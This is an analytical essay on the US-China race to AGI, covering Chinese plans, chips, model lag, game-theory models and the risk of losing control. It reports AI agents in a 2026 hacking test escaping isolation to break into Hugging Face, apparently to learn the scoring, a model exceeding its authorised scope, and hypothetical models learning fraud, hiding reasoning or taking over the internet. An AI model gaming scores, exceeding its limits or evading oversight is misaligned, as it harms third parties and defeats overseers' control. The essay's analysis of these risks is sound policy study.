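China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030, in March 2026. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, counts 52 mentions of AI in it, compared with six in the previous plan. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a Stanford collection of short analyses, he also points out its military metaphors, such as "storm heavily fortified positions", and finds the plan strikingly similar to Trump's AI Action Plan. But Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers made seven of the 28 highest-ranked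 language models that month.

MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that China promised "extraordinary measures" to become a leader in AI and other technologies. The phrase probably comes from a passage in the *15th Five-Year Plan*, where an English translation has "unconventional measures". That passage covers chips, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. It does not list AI models, although the chips and software would help build them.

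The same month, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) wrote in its annual threat assessment that China "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030". This is the most authoritative statement that hawks can cite, but the agencies had made a similar claim a year earlier. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) quotes the 2025 assessment, which described a Chinese strategy to become the "most influential AI power by 2030". Both assessments use the date in China's own 2017 plan, so the agencies may largely be repeating a public goal. The 2026 assessment's section on AI doesn't mention AGI. It says China is spreading AI quickly at home and abroad, with the help of a large pool of talent, plentiful data, government money and foreign partnerships.

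### Is there a state programme to build AGI?

The best documentary evidence for such a programme is also in the new plan, which encourages several kinds of AI research "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The planners also promise feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing clusters", which a serious AGI project would need. In a box on brain science, the last goal in a list mostly about brain health and disease is to build "a brain-inspired general intelligence system".

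None of these items has a budget or a date. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on an internet forum, points out that the plan gives AGI less than half a sentence in 140 pages, and suggests that the plan's drafters don't understand what AGI would mean. They may also just not expect it soon. Johanna Costigan, who writes about Chinese technology policy, notes in the DigiChina collection that the government's work report for 2026 leaves AGI out. She infers that officials consider it a worthwhile long-term research subject, but not pressing enough for a one-year plan. As Luong explained, the Chinese term for AGI also suggests AI with many uses more than a humanlike mind.

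The government has been far more specific about adoption. The State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) sets targets of more than 70% use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The six fields it covers are science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation, and it gives instructions for uses as specific as crop breeding, care for the elderly and disaster warnings. Transformer notes that the document never refers to AGI or superintelligence. But it does support research on new model architectures and very large computing clusters, which could also help an AGI project.

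Sceptics also point to the government's actions. Transformer reports no concerted move to centralise compute, which a state effort to build AGI along American lines would require. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium describes a national network that connects data centres in order to send work to idle machines. Scattered data centres with different chips are poorly suited to training one enormous model. Charles Sun of Yale, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, says the state does not tell companies which models to build. It makes some choices cheaper than others, for example with a proposed 20% price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing.

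Specialists disagree about how Beijing sees AI. China's main economic planning agency has compared it to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which suggests a technology that spreads gradually, with no finish line. Arcesati, in *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, a commentary for the German research institute MERICS, thinks Beijing considers AI unlike any other general-purpose technology. But she expects the planners' big bets to include robots and brain-computer interfaces, so even on her reading China is not putting everything into one giant language model.

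A hawk can object that by this standard the United States is not racing either. The AI Action Plan does not mention AGI, Congress has not funded the Commission's crash programme, and the federal government has not pooled companies' chips. Yet several American companies are trying to build AGI. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) contrasts China's national strategy with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence, but this compares a government with companies. A fairer comparison would also include the aims of Chinese companies.

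### What Chinese companies are trying to build

Some leaders of Chinese AI companies want AGI. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chan writes that Chinese developers talk less than American ones about AGI as a turning point in history, but names two exceptions, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba's chief executive Eddie Wu. Transformer also names the head of Zhipu AI. These exceptions are important partly because Alibaba owns one of China's largest cloud businesses and designs its own AI chips.

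Their budgets are much smaller than their ambitions. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, including the proceeds of its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. With less money and fewer chips, Chinese companies compete in other ways:

- **Efficiency.** Chan reports that DeepSeek's V3.2 model nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 on complex reasoning, probably with far less compute. Alibaba stores its models' numbers less precisely, which can halve the memory they need.
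- **Adoption.** Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, and people have downloaded them more often than American ones from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The companies hope to sell services to the users.
- **Machines.** Chinese firms are putting AI into cars, phones and robots. Robotaxis operate in more than 20 Chinese cities, compared with six in the United States, according to Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California.

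China also has many smaller AI products. By early 2026 its internet regulator had recorded more than 1,177 registrations of generative AI services, nearly a quarter of them from organisations linked to the state, according to Harvard's D3, a research institute. D3 also describes how the city of Liuzhou invested 200 million yuan in the robot maker UBTECH to bring its robots into local car factories. A city investing to improve its car industry has little reason to care who reaches AGI first.

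But sceptics can draw the line between adoption and AGI too sharply. Zhu Songchun, who runs a Beijing institute devoted to general AI, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, believe that true AGI must have a body and learn from the physical world. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* finds that the idea of machines improving themselves to a human level is not uniquely American, and that Chinese researchers differ mainly in their theory of how to get there. For those who think AGI needs a body, deploying robots in factories is also a way to do AGI research. If they are right, American measures of the race miss part of China's effort. But much of that effort will produce little beyond useful robots if American companies are right that scaling up models is enough.

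Hawks can make their case without a state programme, because the Party could take control of whatever a Chinese company built. But the company would need enough chips and money to build AGI. Liang and Wu already want to build it, so much of the argument is about whether Chinese companies can, rather than whether they intend to.

### What would China do with AGI?

China's new plan gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, according to the defence-intelligence company Janes. This is the Chinese term for fighting with AI throughout the armed forces, including in autonomous systems, drones and networks. Hegseth wants much the same for the American military, and neither country needs AGI for it.

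Gabbard (2026), then director of national intelligence, told the House intelligence committee in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* that China wants a world-class military by the middle of the century, the strength to deter the United States and its allies in the region, and the ability to take Taiwan by force. But American intelligence agencies think China would probably prefer to win Taiwan without a war. She also said the Chinese government seeks more influence in its region and the world and wants to fend off threats. Aschenbrenner goes further, writing that it "explicitly seeks a China-centric world order".

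None of this is evidence of a plan for AGI, and a government that mentions AGI in only half a sentence probably has no detailed plan for using it. Hawks are predicting how China would use AGI from the character of its regime, and the prediction is plausible. Beijing may prefer to wait for Taiwan partly because an invasion would be bloody and might fail. If AGI made success certain and limited the bloodshed, that preference could change. The danger therefore depends on premise 2, the claim that AGI would give a decisive advantage.

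### Will Beijing wake up?

In 2024, Aschenbrenner expected China to start racing to AGI later, once the signs became impossible to miss, such as the first automation of software engineering, rapidly growing AI revenue, companies worth $10 trillion and computing clusters that cost $1 trillion. He compared China to Google, which seemed far behind when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 but was a serious competitor a year and a half after it began to concentrate on AI. On this view, today's Chinese documents are weak evidence of what Chinese policy will be in two years.

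Some of the signs he described have since appeared. AI now writes a great deal of software, and American spending on data centres has soared. Chinese planners could see much of this coming when they wrote the new plan, yet they mentioned AGI only briefly. That is some evidence against a sudden awakening, but not strong evidence, because Anthropic announced Mythos a month after the plan and METR published its report on the acceleration of AI research even later.

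In September 2026 the American commentator Richard Hanania asked why China, which routinely censors video games to protect public morals, was not already trying to slow AI research. Officials who expected AGI within a few years would presumably either start a crash programme or clamp down on the companies, and there is no sign of either. Chinese officials may think they can control AGI, or that it is far away. Beijing's refusal to take large deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips also suggests it is not in a desperate hurry.

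An American race could persuade China to race too. The U.S. Intelligence Community writes that America's lead in AI "is driving other global powers to build competitive AI ecosystems". Paul Triolo of the Asia Society notes that Chinese planners wrote the previous five-year plan before the main American chip controls, and that the new one is sharper, more concerned with security and more explicit about removing foreign bottlenecks. The controls probably explain much of the new emphasis on chips, but they can't explain the whole change, because ChatGPT also appeared between the two plans. In Transformer, Ó hÉigeartaigh warns that the story of a race to decisive advantage could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition is real but fears that a strategy based on an incomplete picture of it could be far worse than the threat.

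Hawks can reply that Beijing will notice AGI whatever Washington says, because American companies sell their models all over the world. Beijing can learn about the technology from those products, but it learns more about American intentions when the US government announces that it is seeking dominance. An American crash programme would also give Chinese officials who want their own a very strong argument for it. The prospect that Beijing may come to take AGI seriously is therefore a good reason to protect the laboratories and watch Beijing closely, but a weaker reason to declare a race.

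Aschenbrenner is right that intentions can change much faster than capacity. Beijing could order its companies next month to pool their chips. If that gave a Chinese developer the same boost that Berg and Ho's figures imply for an American one, the boost would be about as large as the American lead. China would gain less at first, because its chips are of many types and spread across many places. The order also would not produce more chips.

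### The 2024 forecasts on chips and electricity

Aschenbrenner thought China might well outbuild the United States, largely because of electricity. He expected power to limit the largest computing clusters more than chips would, because a trillion-dollar cluster would need about 100 gigawatts. In ten years, China had added generating capacity roughly equal to total US capacity.

He has been right about electricity so far. Jeremy Wallace of Johns Hopkins University gives the solar capacity that China added each year.

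| Year | Solar capacity added |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 55 gigawatts |
| 2022 | 88 gigawatts |
| 2023 | 216 gigawatts |
| 2024 | 278 gigawatts |
| 2025 | 315 gigawatts |

Five years of new solar panels give China about 950 gigawatts of rated capacity. Panels produce nothing at night and little under cloud, but even at an average of 15% of that capacity, they supply about 140 gigawatts, more than a trillion-dollar AI cluster would use. The rest of the economy already uses this electricity, and a cluster would need batteries or other power stations at night, but a shortage of power is still unlikely to stop China.

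His forecast about chips has been less accurate. He argued that China's 7-nanometre process, about as fine as the one used to make Nvidia's A100, was good enough for AI, and that Huawei's 910B chip was only two to three times worse than an equivalent Nvidia chip in performance per dollar. He wasn't sure how many of these chips China could make, but he saw "a very reasonable chance" of large-scale production within a few years.

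Chinese chips have proved usable. Alibaba has shipped hundreds of thousands of its own, according to Sun, and Zhipu has adapted its models to run on Huawei's. Cheap electricity makes up for some of their inefficiency, and subsidies have reportedly cut power costs by as much as half at some data centres that use them. But Huawei still produces only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does, and spare electricity cannot make up for a shortage of chips. Schaefer thinks the state can do little more to speed up the engineering, which is why it concentrates on wasting less compute. Chan expects Chinese developers to stay behind on compute for the foreseeable future unless the export controls or China's chip industry change significantly.

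Aschenbrenner expected electricity to limit the largest clusters more than chips would. The "few years" in his forecast are not quite over, but in 2026 chips limit Chinese AI much more than electricity does.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Estimates of the lag depend on the tests and the models that researchers choose.

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag by roughly four months. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimates a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. The American government also runs evaluations, and Michael cited one to the Senate as a sign of a growing lead.

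| Source | Lag | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | about 4 months | Open-weight models |
| UK AI Security Institute | 4 to 7 months | Cyber tasks |
| 80,000 Hours | about 6.5 months | Chinese and American models' scores on dozens of tests |
| Michael | 6 to 12 months | A Pentagon official's overall estimate |

The four figures measure different things. Epoch's is for open-weight models, which include most leading Chinese models but are not all Chinese, so it only roughly indicates China's position. The cyber figure covers the field in which a lead could most quickly become a weapon, but it is a poor guide to robotics or scientific research. Michael's range is the least precise, and it comes from an official, not from a published test.

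The ranges overlap, and they all put China between a few months and a year behind. They aren't close to the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner wants, but they also don't support the claim that China has caught up.

All these comparisons are uncertain because both sides have unreleased models, and a distilled model may do better on familiar tests than on unfamiliar work. Test scores also don't measure how many copies of a model a country can run. The United States has a larger lead in compute than in model quality, and its compute lead would matter a great deal if the best use of AGI were running millions of copies at once.

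### What a lag of months is worth

METR's time horizon gives one way to turn months into a difference in ability. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, a country that is *L* months ahead has AI that can handle tasks longer by a factor of

2^(*L*/4)

The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that the leader's AI can complete tasks that take a person 16 hours.

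| Lag | Factor if task length doubles every 4 months | Factor if it doubles every 7 months | Follower's task length, with 4-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 1.5 | 8 hours |
| 7 months | 3.4 | 2 | about 4 hours 45 minutes |
| 12 months | 8 | 3.3 | 2 hours |
| 24 months | 64 | 11 | 15 minutes |

With four-month doubling, the lags in the UK institute's range correspond to a factor of 2 to 3.4, which separates two fairly similar assistants. The two-year lead that the hawks' safety plan needs is different in kind from the lead they have, because it corresponds to a factor of 64, the difference between a system that can do two days' work and one that can answer a quick request.

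The result depends heavily on the doubling time. At the older rate of seven months, a two-year lead amounts to a factor of only 11. If progress speeds up, the same lag in months means a larger gap in ability, which helps the hawks' case unless Chinese companies speed up as well. Fithian's finding that some doublings are much easier than others is another reason not to treat the factors as exact.

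Even an exact factor would not measure military power. Time horizons come mostly from software tasks that have a clear goal and no enemy trying to make the AI fail. A weapon has to work against an opponent who jams its sensors, feeds it false information and changes tactics after the first attack. Armed forces also have to adopt it, and The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model* argues that the fastest military will win.

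A follower whose AI can handle only shorter tasks can also make up for it with more human labour. If China's AI can work alone for only two hours, engineers can divide a 16-hour job into eight parts and check each one. They will finish later and pay more, but get much of the same result. Missiles and submarines take years to design in any case, so an eightfold advantage in task length might save the leader a good deal of money without leaving the follower defenceless.

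Some jobs are harder to divide into shorter tasks. To break into a well-defended network, an AI system may have to find several flaws, combine them and adapt when something goes wrong, all before anyone notices. If the leader's system can finish such an attack and the follower's fails at the last step, a small difference in the length of task each system can complete decides the outcome. As Danzig said, though, this kind of advantage is perishable.

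## Whether the winner could control the AI

A lead in AI is worth having only if the leading country can control what it builds (premise 7). Otherwise, the system will not serve that country.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can reliably correct or stop them. The leading hawks accept that this could happen but think it is unlikely or avoidable enough to justify going first. The dispute is therefore about how large the risk is and how much a race adds to it.

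### How the hawks answer

Aschenbrenner worked on this problem at OpenAI. In the "Superalignment" chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he calls controlling AI much smarter than people an unsolved but solvable technical problem. Developers steer current models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's behaviour and training strengthens the behaviour they rate highly. The method fails when the raters cannot judge what they see. If a superhuman system wrote a million lines of code in a programming language it had invented, raters could not tell whether the code contained a back door, so training could not penalise one.

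Aschenbrenner gives the example of a model that learns by trial and error to run a business and make money. It may learn to lie, commit fraud and hack, simply because doing so sometimes makes money. Developers would want to add constraints such as "don't break the law", but they can enforce these only when they notice a violation. Aschenbrenner says nobody knows whether such systems will turn out badly.

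An intelligence explosion would make all this harder. RLHF could stop working in less than a year, and the first serious failures might already be catastrophic. Developers would probably also lose the safeguard of being able to read a model's reasoning. Current models reason partly in written English, but Aschenbrenner expects more efficient, unreadable forms of reasoning to replace it.

His plan is to "muddle through" in two stages. Researchers would first align systems that are only somewhat better than people, with several kinds of help:

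- Checking work is easier than doing it. An expert can judge in hours a paper that took months to write.
- AI assistants can point human reviewers to suspicious lines of code.
- Good behaviour on easy tasks may carry over to hard ones. Aschenbrenner and his colleagues tested this by having a small model supervise a larger one, which closed some of the gap between them.
- Researchers can look for signs of deception inside the model, though he considers a complete account of how a superhuman model works a long shot.

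Millions of copies of these systems would then do the alignment research for their successors. Aschenbrenner raises the main objections himself. People might not be able to trust what the systems told them about alignment, and safety research might fall behind if the international race he thinks America must win put pressure on everyone to improve capabilities first.

Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the world is "considerably closer to real danger" in 2026 than it was in 2023. But he rejects the belief that doom is inevitable and treats loss of control as a serious risk that careful developers can manage. He wants limited rules for now, and would support much stronger action only if there were stronger evidence of imminent danger. This is reasonable if the evidence arrives gradually, but less so if Aschenbrenner is right that the first clear warning in an intelligence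 explosion could be the catastrophe itself.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission barely mentions the problem, which Kuiken expected the country to deal with as it went along.

### Three arguments that racing defeats itself

In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) calls the race to AGI a "suicide race". Unlike an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, a suicide race makes both sides lose massively as soon as either one finishes. He thinks this would happen with AGI because people are closer to building it than to knowing how to control it. He argues that most alignment work trains language models not to say harmful things, which may leave their goals unchanged. He also expects the first AGI to combine language models with memory, databases and other software, and says research on controlling such hybrids has hardly begun.

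Tegmark challenges companies to publish a plan for controlling AGI. If a company claims to have a secret plan, he will assume it is lying, because even a company that lost the race would benefit from sharing a plan that helped the winner keep control. This inference is slightly hasty, since a plan might also reveal how to build a better model, which would give the company a reason to keep it secret. Still, it is fair to ask anyone who wants to race for a plan, and Aschenbrenner offers a list of promising research directions.

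Tegmark would have countries pursue "tool AI" instead of AGI. He defines tool AI as AI that people can control and that helps them achieve specific goals, such as finding drugs or driving cars. Governments would approve AI as they approve medicines and aircraft. Jet engines must have a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour of operation, and AGI developers would have to provide a comparable figure. Each government would adopt such rules for its own citizens' sake, so none would need to wait for a treaty. The weak point is the definition, which requires that people can control a tool but doesn't say how a regulator could tell which systems meet that requirement.

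Tegmark's conclusion follows if loss of control is nearly certain. He considers a timely solution "highly unlikely", judging from his research group's work on AI safety since 2017, but he gives no probability. If the risk were 10 or 20%, a government that feared Chinese domination might decide to accept it.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, take no position on how likely loss of control is. They argue that whatever the risk is, it is higher if premise 2 is true. Loss of control would do more damage, because a system that could overwhelm any superpower's armed forces could also overwhelm those of its owner. It would also be more likely. To give its owner a decisive advantage, the first superintelligence would have to be far better than every other AI system, including those only months behind it. That requires extremely rapid improvement, since rivals could keep up with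 gradual improvement or intervene to stop it. Rapid improvement leaves developers the least time to replace control methods that stop working.

This argument is hard to answer for anyone who, like Aschenbrenner, expects the decisive advantage to come from an intelligence explosion. A hawk could say that the leader will pull away steadily over several years, with time to be careful. Katzke and Futerman reply that the losing side would notice and act, and that methods would spread across borders before the gap became decisive. A steady lead is closer to the compute-based lead Amodei hopes for. It is safer, but it gives less reason to think that the leader could dominate everyone else.

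Katzke and Futerman also doubt that the United States could have both peace and a comfortable lead. China might leave an American project alone because it did not understand superintelligence, but then it would not be racing either. It might not know how advanced the project was, but new data centres and their electricity use are hard to hide. Or it might believe that it could still win, but then the race would be close and leave no time for extra safety work. The argument assumes that China would risk an attack rather than accept defeat, but its restraint over export controls suggests that a government may tolerate a lot before taking that risk.

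In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five dangers: a takeover by misaligned AI, deliberate misuse of obedient AI, a war to prevent a rival from getting AGI, a series of smaller disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI that nobody intended. A technical solution to alignment would directly remove only the first. Preventing the others requires laws, agreements and institutions, which take more time to develop than a race allows.

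They take seriously the hawks' claim that faster progress helps safety research. Researchers learn more from advanced systems than from primitive ones, and advanced systems can do some of the research. In reply they use a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as the most capable AI it has built is within the range it knows how to handle. Tests can show the developer that its next model will be outside that range, but even good tests are of little use if the developer is unable to stop.

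A race also shortens the time researchers have to study each generation of AI and work with it before a more dangerous one replaces it. If the pace of development doubles, that time is halved. A race could bring in more money and computing power for safety research, which would make up for some of the lost time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the opposite, because competitors have a strong incentive to put their people and chips into capabilities.

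### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

The hawks' best reply is that the risk exists whoever builds AGI. If the United States holds back and China does not, Americans face the same danger of losing control, with no say in how carefully anyone handles it. A country with a lead can at least use some of that time to work on safety, as Aschenbrenner proposes.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens. They think such certainty is unrealistic, and they use a set of payoffs to show how their objections change the choice. They intend only the ranking of the payoffs to matter.

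| Result for one country | As hawks see it | With the risks of a race | With doubts about a decisive advantage too |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hawks' column describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude from the last column that racing no longer dominates. Strictly speaking, racing is still never worse than restraint, since it scores the same if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races.

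Their case therefore also depends on the claim that one country's choice affects the other's. An American race would persuade Beijing that it had to race too, while American restraint would leave room for agreements and threats. If China were certain to race whenever the United States did, restraint would be better, by the numbers in the last column, as long as it reduced the chance of a Chinese race to below two thirds.

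Katzke and Futerman think the dangers are so great that the situation is a "trust dilemma", in which each country would rather hold back if it expected the other to do the same. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1, and being left behind 0. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when

10*q* > 2*q* + (1 − *q*)

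which means when *q* is above one ninth, or about 11%. So little trust would be enough that even unreliable inspections could support an agreement. But the result depends on the 10. If mutual restraint were worth 3, each country would need to be at least 50% confident in the other. And a hawk who values an American victory more than a world without superintelligence would give racing alone the highest score, which brings back the prisoner's dilemma. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

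### Does a race create a margin for safety or use it up?

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a less capable team can win by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

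A team gets a payoff of 1 for its own success, 0 for a disaster and 1 − *e* for a rival's success, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway, it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the loss:

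*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*)

up to the maximum of 1. The table applies this formula, and the corresponding ones for teams that know more, to the case of μ = 1, in which differences in skill count for as much as differences in care.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
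| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity make a disaster more likely here. So does more knowledge, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a stronger reason to take risks. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, which supports Aschenbrenner's plan to combine the American laboratories. They also suggest building trust between teams, which is hard to reconcile with talk of global dominance.

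The United States and China are probably closest to the last column, because anyone can compare their released models. In that case the leader's level of safety is

*s* = Δ/*e*

where Δ is its lead in capability. The follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety, and the leader can take precautions up to the point at which the follower would find that worthwhile. At full enmity, a lead of 0.2 leaves an 80% chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.5 reduces it to 50%.

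This is a mathematical version of the hawks' argument for a margin, and it supports their main point that a larger lead makes the leader safer. But Δ measures only capability. A team that moves ahead by skipping precautions does not increase Δ, and it gives up the safety that the lead was supposed to provide. Unlike skipping tests to release a model sooner, keeping chips from China or protecting algorithmic secrets could widen the margin without making American developers less careful.

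Even a real gain in capability can fail to improve safety if it makes the rivals more hostile. A lead of 0.2 with an enmity of 0.5 gives a safety level of 0.4. If an aggressive policy raised the lead to 0.3 but also raised the enmity to 1, the safety level would fall to 0.3.

The model also helps explain why a national lead may not make companies careful. OpenAI's nearest competitor is in San Francisco, not China, so its own Δ is its lead over Anthropic or Google. That lead may be close to zero even when the United States is six months ahead of China. The American laboratories could use the national lead for safety only if a rule bound them all.

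This simple model assumes that teams choose their precautions once and cannot pause later, and that safety work only slows them down. In reality, customers and generals also want systems that do what they are told, so the benefits of some safety work make up for the delay. The model also excludes enmity above 1, which would describe a government that preferred a disaster to its rival's victory.

### An illustration

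A rough calculation shows how the choice depends on the size of the risk and on how bad a Chinese victory would be. Value AGI under American control at 1, AGI under Chinese control at *v*, and loss of control at 0. Suppose that racing gives the United States a 90% chance of being first, while slowing down gives it 60%. Suppose also that slowing down carries a 10% risk of loss of control and racing carries a risk *r*, whichever country comes first. None of these figures is an estimate. The expected values are:

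- Racing: (1 − *r*) × (0.9 + 0.1*v*)
- Slowing down: 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.4*v*)

If a Chinese victory is worth 0.3 and racing carries a 20% risk, racing scores 0.744 and slowing down scores 0.648. Racing scores higher until its risk reaches about 30%. If a Chinese victory is worth 0.7 and racing still carries a 20% risk, slowing down scores higher, at 0.792 to 0.776.

| Value of Chinese-controlled AGI (*v*) | Score for slowing down | Risk above which slowing down is better |
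|---|---|---|
| 0 (as bad as loss of control) | 0.540 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.648 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.720 | 24% |
| 0.7 | 0.792 | 18% |
| 1 (as good as American control) | 0.900 | 10% |

Two people who agree on the risk can therefore still disagree about racing, because they disagree about premise 4. A commenter on *The Hopium Wars* similarly suggests that the main disagreement is over whether loss of control or permanent authoritarianism is the greater danger. But on these assumptions, if the risk is above 40%, slowing down is better even for someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as losing control. Shlegeris expects that AI would probably take over if companies built superintelligence within a year, which puts his estimate of the risk above 40%.

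The calculation is generous to slowing down in one respect. It assumes that American restraint reduces the risk to 10% even when China finishes first. If China ignored the example and ran a 20% risk, the score for slowing down at *v* = 0.7 would be

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.764

and racing would narrowly win again. This is the hawks' reply in numbers, and it succeeds or fails with the assumption that American caution would not make China more careful.

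The calculation may also exaggerate how much a slowdown would reduce the American chance of being first. If the chance fell only to 75%, the two policies would be almost equal at *v* = 0.3, where racing had been well ahead.

### The evidence from 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents taking part in a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. About a week after the attack, and after Hugging Face had disclosed it, OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible. METR investigated independently and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

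The incident fits Aschenbrenner's warning that trial and error can teach a system to break rules when doing so is useful. It also shows that one of the best-funded developers could lose track of what its agents were doing. However, a hacking test encourages hacking, and OpenAI regained control. The agents appeared to be interested in their score, which is quite different from planning to seize power. That interest is still worrying for anyone who wants to give similar agents a larger role in research, because they would again be working towards a score that people had set.

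OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Optimists can say that the tests found the problem and OpenAI gave up a release in a very competitive market. In Carlsmith's terms, the developer received a warning and was able to stop. Pessimists can reply that the fault appeared in one of OpenAI's most advanced models even though the company had been trying to prevent this kind of fault since July. A laboratory can also keep using a shelved model for its own research.

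Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report released with the model in September, is more reassuring. It rates the risk from misalignment as "low". Anthropic knows its model better than outsiders do, but it is judging its own product. "Low" is also far from the failure rate that Tegmark would require, and the rating covers a model that people can still supervise fairly well. The rating therefore supports the view that developers can manage current systems, but it provides little evidence about systems that no human can check.

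Much then depends on whether AI can do alignment research, and progress toward that has been uneven. OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which can, under human direction, do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system like that could also run many alignment experiments. But models did poorly on the METR test tasks that required judgment, and alignment research requires a lot of it. For example, researchers have to decide what would count as evidence that a system is trustworthy before they can measure its trustworthiness.

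Capabilities research has clearer measures of success than alignment research, so AI may automate it first. In that case, an intelligence explosion would begin with AI far better at improving itself than at making its successors safe. The leading laboratory would then need to hold back capabilities until alignment research caught up, but a rival a few months behind would put it under strong pressure to keep going.

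## Whether slowing down would hand the lead to China

In September 2026 Amodei, who had argued for two years that democracies must lead in AI, called on companies to slow down. The dispute that followed was largely about premise 5, the claim that the two sides cannot reach a reliable agreement to slow down before one of them is clearly ahead. If the claim is true, the United States cannot slow down without weakening its own position.

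### Why a treaty might not hold

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects the signatories of an AI treaty to cheat, because a lead of a few months could be decisive. He calls the danger "breakout", meaning that either government could secretly start an intelligence explosion. He adds that governments will take the dangers of AGI seriously only once they also see what they could gain from it.

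Aschenbrenner thinks an AI treaty would be unstable in the way a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons would have been. After abolition, the first country to rebuild a few weapons could have threatened all the others. The nuclear treaties of the 1980s were much more stable because they left each superpower with so many weapons that cheating would have gained it little. Aschenbrenner adds that arms limits are fragile when technology is changing fast, and cites the naval limits agreed after the First World War. He is also unimpressed by the results of climate treaties, which address what he considers a far easier problem.

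A simple formula shows what the argument depends on. Suppose a treaty holds both countries to a fraction *p* of the ordinary pace of progress. One of them runs a secret programme at *k* times the ordinary pace, and the other takes *d* months to find out. The cheat then gains

(*k* − *p*) × *d*

months of ordinary progress. If the treaty halves the pace and the secret programme runs at the ordinary pace for six months, the cheat gains three months. If the programme sets off an intelligence explosion ten times as fast as ordinary progress, the cheat gains 57 months in the same time. But if the programme has so few chips that it runs at 30% of the ordinary pace, it makes less progress than the treaty allows in the open.

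Aschenbrenner's argument is therefore strongest just before an intelligence explosion, the period he has in mind. It is weaker against a treaty that governments sign earlier and can enforce quickly. It also relies on premise 2, because a gain of three months is worth the risk of discovery only if three months can be decisive.

### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for wanting slower progress. The first is that AI has been improving drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps build its own successors, and he fears that developers will lose the ability to understand and control it. The second is that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over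 the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

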